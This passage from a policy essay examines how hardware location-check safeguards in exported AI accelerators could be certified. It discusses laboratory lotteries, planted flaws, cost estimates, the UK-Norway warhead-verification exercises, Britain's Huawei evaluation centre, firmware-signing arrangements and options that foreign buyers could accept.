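Planted flaws reduce this problem, because the agency knows which flaws are there. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person paying for a report secretly changes what the inspector should find. For a chip, the agency could randomly choose two weaknesses, such as a disabled voltage sensor and a missing signature check, from a long list and have the designer build them into the test samples. A competent laboratory that finds each flaw 80 per cent of the time would miss both in 4 per cent of evaluations,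 while one that hadn't done the work would miss both almost every time.

The agency should prepare the samples with planted flaws itself where it can, because a designer who prepared them would know the flaws and could tip off the laboratory. Only test chips should accept the weakened firmware, or a smuggler who obtained a copy could load it onto a real accelerator. Planted flaws are a better test of a team's diligence than of its imagination, since a team can find every familiar weakness and still miss a new one.

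A repeat check gives the laboratory less reason to be lenient. If a second team repeats a fifth of the attacks, and repeating a skipped attack exposes the omission half the time, each skipped attack has a 10 per cent chance of exposure. That is twice the 5 per cent at which leniency stopped being profitable in the earlier example.

The cost would be modest. Suppose the fund pays for ten evaluations a year at $1 million each, repeat checks add a fifth to that, and five officials cost $240,000 each. The total is $13.2 million a year, or $6.60 per chip if designers export 2 million accelerators. A charge per chip would also suit small designers better than a fee per evaluation, because a company that sold 20,000 chips would pay $132,000 instead of more than $1 million.

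Nobody has shown that chip laboratories are as lenient as Gujarat's auditors were. Government reviewers read many of the laboratories' reports, which should catch careless work, and the long-lived Infineon flaws could have been hard to find. But a reviewer can't easily tell from a report whether the laboratory seriously attempted an attack that it describes as impractical. Evidence of leniency is also missing partly because nobody repeats the tests.

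### Few laboratories and many secrets

A lottery works best with many laboratories to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, but far fewer laboratories can open a modern chip, probe its wiring and disturb its power supply with the necessary precision. Suppose four qualify for accelerators. If one has advised the designer and another has no free staff, the agency has only two to draw from, and each will probably test the designer's chips every few years.

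Suppose each evaluation takes three person-months, as for a smartcard, and repeat checks add 20%. Ten evaluations a year would then take 36 person-months, or three full-time specialists. Even if accelerators took five times as long, 15 people could do the work. But these specialists are rare, and their laboratories already have work from makers of bank cards and phones. A fund that guaranteed several years of evaluations could persuade more laboratories to buy the equipment and train staff.

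Random assignment also wastes knowledge, because a laboratory that has spent months learning how Nvidia's root of trust works can test the next version faster than a newcomer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. For accelerators, one laboratory could handle a chip generation and all its firmware updates, and the agency could pick one at random again for the next generation. If a new laboratory needs two extra person-months at $30,000 each to learn the design, the change costs $60,000, or 30 cents per chip on sales of 200,000.

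Small markets may encourage better work, because a laboratory with few competitors and a valuable reputation has more to lose from a scandal. The Gujarat paper acknowledges this possibility but adds that recent American history gives little reason to rely on it. The credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are the obvious example.

Designers will object most strongly to sharing secrets with a laboratory they didn't choose. The laboratory needs circuit diagrams and source code to test a chip thoroughly, but it may also work for the designer's rivals or be in a country the designer distrusts. Leaked documents would also help smugglers.

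India's rules address part of this problem. They treat unauthorised disclosure as professional misconduct, which can end an auditor's registration, and bar auditors with a financial interest in the company or a recent advisory role. A chip agency could add a few protections:

- The designer may reject one laboratory from the pool without giving a reason. A right to reject several would restore its power to choose.
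- Evaluators read the most sensitive documents at the designer's office and take no copies away.
- The team that repeats the attacks gets written instructions and ordinary chips from customers, but no source code.

The last of these keeps the second team from becoming another possible source of leaks. It also weakens the repeat check, because the team can confirm that an attack fails as described but can't easily look for a better one. That seems acceptable when the main purpose is to find out whether the original laboratory did its job.

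### Public, private and industry certifiers

A government laboratory has no client to please and can use attack methods that intelligence agencies won't share with private companies. But it has to compete with chip companies for staff while paying government salaries, and politicians can cut its budget or press it for quick approvals. Its secrecy can also harm the public, because an intelligence agency that found a flaw in an accelerator might keep quiet so that it could use the flaw itself.

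Private laboratories already have the equipment and can expand faster than a government department. Their weakness is their commercial relationship with the designer, but paying them centrally and assigning them at random largely removes it. Accreditation cannot replace these changes, since Gujarat's auditors were officially certified too.

Industry bodies write good technical requirements quickly because their members build and buy the products. They make good certifiers when those members also bear the losses. The card networks, for example, had strong reason to demand secure payment terminals, and the large cloud companies behind the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. reviews want firmware that keeps intruders out of their servers. But the cloud companies have much less reason to pay for a test of whether a cloud company can secretly move its own accelerators.

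The best way to check a safeguard against the chip's owner is therefore to combine private laboratories, a public agency and industry reviews. Accredited laboratories would attack the chips. The agency would choose and pay the laboratories, repeat some of their work and sign the certificate. It would need a small laboratory of its own to prepare planted flaws and settle disputes. Industry reviews could cover routine firmware updates, where cloud companies and the government mostly want the same thing.

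This would require more from Commerce than FIPS 140-3 does now. NIST's existing reviewers could run the fund and the draw with some more staff. BIS could then make the certificate a condition of a licence without judging the technical evidence. Separating the two jobs would also help if BIS came under pressure to approve a large sale, because its licensing officials would not control the test results.

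### Random faults and determined opponents

Safety standards are a poor guide to testing hardware safeguards because they deal mainly with random part failures and design mistakes. For the most critical car functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10 random hardware failures per billion hours of use. At a rate of 10 per billion hours, about nine of 100,000 accelerators running all year would fail, and engineers could plan for those failures and replace the chips.

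Smugglers' attacks don't succeed at a steady rate. There may be no successful attacks for three years and then thousands in a week, because somebody has found a method that works on every chip of that model. Past performance is little help in predicting when this will happen.

Duplication also protects less against an attacker than against random failure. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Aircraft designers rely on this kind of arithmetic. But an attacker who can exploit a flaw in one security check can also beat a second check with the same flaw. A second check adds much protection only if beating it requires a different attack, as when an inspector's visit is added to a ping.

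Safety regulators also learn from accidents, which are hard to hide. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes within five months. A successful attack on a location check, however, produces normal-looking replies, so it may go unnoticed.

Carmaking and aviation have had to add separate standards for attacks, with ISO/SAE 21434 covering cybersecurity alongside ISO 26262 in cars, and security standards alongside DO-254 in aviation. A chip regulator should therefore take its tests from security evaluation, but borrow safety regulators' methods for dealing with dishonest companies. These include making unannounced visits, sampling products from the open market and comparing purchases with sales, and they are already designed for cases where someone may be trying to deceive the inspector.

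The timing of tests would also have to change. An aircraft part that was safe enough when approved usually remains so until it wears out or somebody alters it, but even an unaltered accelerator becomes easier to attack as researchers publish new methods and equipment gets cheaper. The fund could pay a different laboratory to attack each certified design again every year while large numbers of the chips remain in use abroad. Retesting 30 designs at $100,000 each would add $3 million a year, or $1.50 for each of the 2 million chips exported.

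## Certificates that foreign buyers and rival governments could accept

A certificate that satisfies the US Commerce Department may not satisfy buyers or officials in Malaysia or China. An American company designed the chip, only that company can sign its firmware, and the chip responds to a server because American law requires it. The buyer's government therefore has good reason to ask what else the chip can do.

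### Beijing's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip and hand over supporting documents. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China about two weeks earlier. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator's statement cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely.

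Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). But press reports in August said officials were discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold few of them in the following months. When Trump allowed sales of the better H200 that December, analysts doubted Beijing would let companies buy it, TRT World reported. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

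The security complaint is only part of the explanation. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and CSIS notes that Beijing had already used American export controls to justify large investments in domestic designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Even a perfect certificate might therefore have changed nothing in China. It could matter more to governments that have no chip industry to protect and want to know what they are buying.

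A seller's denial is weak evidence for foreign buyers and rival governments. A little over four months after the summons, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software to estimate where its chips are. The confirmation is consistent with Nvidia's earlier denial, because customers could choose whether to install the software, but a suspicious official could easily read it as an admission.

### What the host and the inspector need to know

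Arms-control specialists have worked on a similar problem for decades. When one country inspects another's nuclear weapons, the host country needs to know that the measuring equipment is safe to use near the weapons and reveals only what the two sides agreed to share. The inspector needs to know that the equipment's readings are accurate and that the host has not tampered with it. Specialists call the host's assurance "certification" and the inspector's "authentication" (*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, 2024). Both words have other meanings in chip security.

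The two assurances conflict because the host wants to take the equipment apart to look for hidden functions, which also gives it an ideal opportunity to tamper with the equipment. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, an inspecting country that brought its own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could then partly dismantle it for up to eight hours while an inspector watched.

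In a location check, the accelerator is the measuring equipment, BIS is the inspector, and the hosts are the data-centre owner and its government. Hosts want to know that the chip sends out no customer data and contains no hidden off-switch. The Chip Security Act can't be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, but that wouldn't reassure hosts much, because another law could direct it to. BIS has to trust equipment that the host keeps for years with no inspector present.

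Better design could ease the host's worry without weakening the check. The operator could place a gateway, a small computer that it controls, between its chips and the internet. For each check, the gateway would let in one random number and let out one signed reply in an agreed format. The host might still fear that a particular number is a secret command to shut down. To prevent this, the gateway could hash the server's number together with a random number of its own and pass only the result to the chip, so that the server couldn't choose what the chip receives. The gateway would send its own number along with the reply, so BIS's server could recompute the hash and verify the reply. Any delay the gateway adds could only make the chip look farther away, not closer.

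The reply needs similar care because many signature methods include a random value, in which a chip could hide a few bits of stolen data. The two sides should pick a method that allows only one valid signature for each message. Fleet Intelligence would be harder to restrict in this way because it also collects operating data. No gateway can stop an off-switch built to trigger on a certain date.

### Lessons from the UK-Norway exercises

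Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, worked together on equipment that both a host and an inspector could trust. Their main project was an information barrier, which processes a detector's secret radiation measurements of an object in a closed container and releases only an unclassified result, such as whether the object matches the host's declaration. According to the UK Government, the team used radioactive cobalt-60 in place of weapon material so that British and Norwegian engineers could discuss every part of the design freely.

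In June 2009 Britain and Norway tested two jointly designed prototypes at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. The UK Government (2010) called this the technology's first field test. The countries swapped roles for the exercise, which made each side experience the other's worries. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed host, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. Britain played Torland in 2010, according to slides from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2016).

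Three practices from this field serve both sides:

- In joint design, both sides know what every component is for, so an unexplained part stands out to either of them.
- Random selection stops whoever supplies the equipment from knowing which unit the other side will use.
- Inspection of spares lets the inspector take units home and dismantle them. The unit that measured the warhead may hold secrets and has to stay behind, but an unused spare holds none.

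Suppose the host supplies ten identical boxes. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. If the inspector can recognise an alteration, a host that altered one box has a one-in-ten chance of going undetected, and a host that altered more than one will certainly be caught. If the inspector supplies the boxes instead, the host can use the same procedure to look for hidden transmitters.

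Certification is weakest at recognising alterations. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) warns that nobody can yet fully inspect digital circuits with features smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, and proposes simpler analogue electronics instead. An accelerator has billions of features far smaller than that. The paper also says that no country has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms-control agreement. The verification methods have worked in exercises between friendly countries, a much easier test than a treaty between rivals.

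### Britain's Huawei laboratory

Britain has more experience of checking a foreign company's equipment in daily use. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei supplied much of the equipment in British phone networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury to look for weaknesses in that equipment. Huawei owned and paid for the centre and employed its staff, who all needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

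A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 to the risk of Huawei "effectively policing themselves", according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013). It wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to take over Huawei's security evaluation centre. The UK Government's subsequent review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), kept the centre's staff at Huawei because they needed full access to products, source code and engineers, and Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have complicated access for outsiders.

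The government also took control in other ways. GCHQ would lead the choice of senior staff. It also chaired a new oversight board, with Huawei as deputy chair, and had the final say in disputes. Every year the government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The centre sent its findings to the government, the phone companies and Huawei at the same time, but it could withhold details of a nationally significant flaw from Huawei until British networks had protected themselves, as it did in 2019.

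This arrangement produced blunt reports even though the vendor paid for it. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. In its *2018 Annual Report* (2018), the board could offer only "limited assurance" that this would hold in the long term. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies in 2018, and more in 2019. The government's experts blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

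For years, however, the centre couldn't be sure it was examining the right software. Huawei gave it source code, the human-readable form of a program, but networks run binaries, the machine code produced from it. Huawei's process for turning source code into binaries was so disorderly that the HCSEC Oversight Board could not confirm in 2019 that the two matched. By the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre had verified the match for eight product builds. A match shows only that the evaluators read the right code, which may still be insecure.

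The centre also learned little about one version from checking another. Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and each version needed its own analysis. Huawei said they all came from a single global product line but didn't prove it, so Britain couldn't rely on tests done in other countries.

Vendor ownership caused smaller problems. In 2020 Huawei delivered six of the nine requested pieces of hardware late, and a contract dispute limited the government's choice of which products the centre analysed, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board judged that the late deliveries had done no harm, although auditors had reported similar delays in earlier years.

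American sanctions did more damage because they led Huawei to replace American components, and the centre expected to need much more hardware analysis to reach the same confidence in the new products. In July 2020 the government advised phone companies to stop buying some of the new products, partly because it doubted that anyone could check them well enough. It also announced that Huawei equipment would be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. Even a laboratory that keeps a government informed can't ensure that the government will still accept a supplier when the supply chain or the politics change.

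The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020. A laboratory that size would cost about $9.4 million a year, using the $240,000 a year that the Congressional Budget Office assumes for each BIS employee. For a country importing 100,000 accelerators a year, that is $94 per chip. Ten countries with a laboratory each would spend $94 million a year, mostly repeating one another's work.

### Who signs the firmware

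Nvidia could sign a different version of its firmware the day after a foreign laboratory approved it, so who controls the signing key matters as much as the test. Few buyers would accept firmware that their own government could secretly change, and even fewer would accept firmware that a foreign government could secretly change.

The mildest remedy would let Nvidia keep the key but require it to enter the hash of every firmware version in a public log before any chip accepted it. Nvidia could then no longer give one customer a special version without leaving a public record. A stronger remedy would make chips accept an update only when both Nvidia and an agency in the buyer's country had signed it, so neither could change the firmware alone. But the agency could block a fix that made location checks harder to cheat, so an export licence would need a deadline for approving updates. Both remedies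 need new boot code, so they are options for future chips.

The keys that chips use to sign attestation reports should exist only inside the chips. A buyer's government that had copies could fake a chip's location. The designer could too, if its factory kept copies, and might do so to make an honest owner look like a smuggler. A design in which each chip generates its own key and never releases it would suit both sides better than one in which the factory writes the key into fuses.

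### Four arrangements for accelerators

The cheapest arrangement is mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's certificate without repeating the tests. About 30 countries, including the United States, Malaysia, Singapore and India but not China, already do this under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement.

The arrangement's limits would be a serious problem for accelerators. Members generally recognise evaluations only up to EAL2, which covers attackers with basic potential. The hypothetical accelerator scored 25 points, enough to resist moderate attackers, but other members would recognise its certificate only for resistance to basic ones. Recognition can reach EAL4 if an international working group writes a shared protection profile and the members endorse it, but that still covers only enhanced-basic attackers. A member can also refuse a certificate that conflicts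 with its laws, or one for a product that will protect classified information. EU countries recognise one another's EUCC certificates at higher levels, but this would not help a buyer outside the EU, such as one in Malaysia.

Testing in the buyer's own laboratory gives the host more assurance, as it did in Britain. Accelerators have an advantage over Huawei's base stations because each chip's attestation report includes a hash of its firmware. If the laboratory can build identical firmware from the source code, it can compare its own hash with the reported one. It would still have to trust the circuits and boot code that produce the report.

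The United States would worry that a flaw the laboratory found could help smugglers defeat location checks, and that the laboratory's government might keep quiet about it, as Britain sometimes did for a while with flaws in Huawei equipment. American export rules also cover technical data, so Nvidia might need a licence to share its designs. Washington might well grant a licence for a laboratory in Japan but would be very unlikely to grant one for a laboratory in China.

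An international body could test chips once for everybody and share control of the signing key. Ansari discusses a related proposal in which several governments must approve a large training run. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would hold the keys, how to choose the signatories, or what to do when one doesn't answer. The number of signatures required greatly affects whether an urgent fix goes out on time. Suppose five governments each have a 90 per cent chance of approving a fix within a week. If all five must sign, the fix goes out on time in 59 per cent of cases. If any three are enough, that rises to 99 per cent, but three allies can then overrule the other two.

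The last arrangement relies on open designs, such as Caliptra, and on comparing sampled chips with them. If a maker had altered 1 per cent of a large shipment, a government would need to examine about 300 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. Destroying that many chips would cost $7.5 million at $25,000 each. If the maker had altered only ten chips in 100,000 and intended those ten for one ministry, the same sample would have only a 3 per cent chance of including one. The better defence is to pick the ministry's chips at random from stock that many customers share, so that the maker can't direct altered ones to it.

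If every chip had a hidden function, any sample would contain it, but the examiners might not recognise it. Caliptra's published files describe its circuits but not the exact physical layout on each company's chip, and the rest of an accelerator's design is secret. Ansari reports that experts think the highest level of AI auditing, which includes destructive tests on sampled hardware, is not yet feasible.

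| Arrangement | Who pays | Who holds the firmware-signing key | What the buyer's government would still doubt | What the US would still doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | The designer | The designer | Whether a foreign laboratory looked for hidden functions | Whether a foreign certifier was too lenient |
| Buyer's own laboratory | The designer, as Huawei did, or the buyer's government | The designer, perhaps with a second signature from the buyer's country | Whether the silicon matches the documents | Whether the laboratory passes on flaws |
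| International body | Member governments, or a charge per chip | Several governments jointly | Whether a bloc of members controls it | The same, and whether secrets leak |
| Open design and sampled chips | Designers for the design, the buyer's government for the samples | The designer, with a public log | Whether anyone can see a change in such small circuits | Whether publication helps attackers |

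For countries such as Malaysia and India, the most promising choice is a shared protection profile combined with a regional laboratory that several buyers' governments staff together. The profile should require the laboratory to test both for hidden functions and for resistance to tampering by the owner. The designer could pay into a common fund, and a public log would list every firmware version. Some doubt about the silicon would remain, but these governments already accept that doubt about the processors they buy for their own ministries.

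A treaty between the United States and China would need much more. Each country would be both host and inspector, so American officials would have to accept evidence from Chinese accelerators on the same terms they offered China for Nvidia's. Neither government is likely to let the other's engineers study its best chips. Both would probably accept simple, separate equipment, such as a meter on a data centre's power supply, sooner than any certificate for the accelerator itself. The two sides would design this equipment together and could take it apart. It would reveal less about what the chips were doing, but each side could check nearly all of it.
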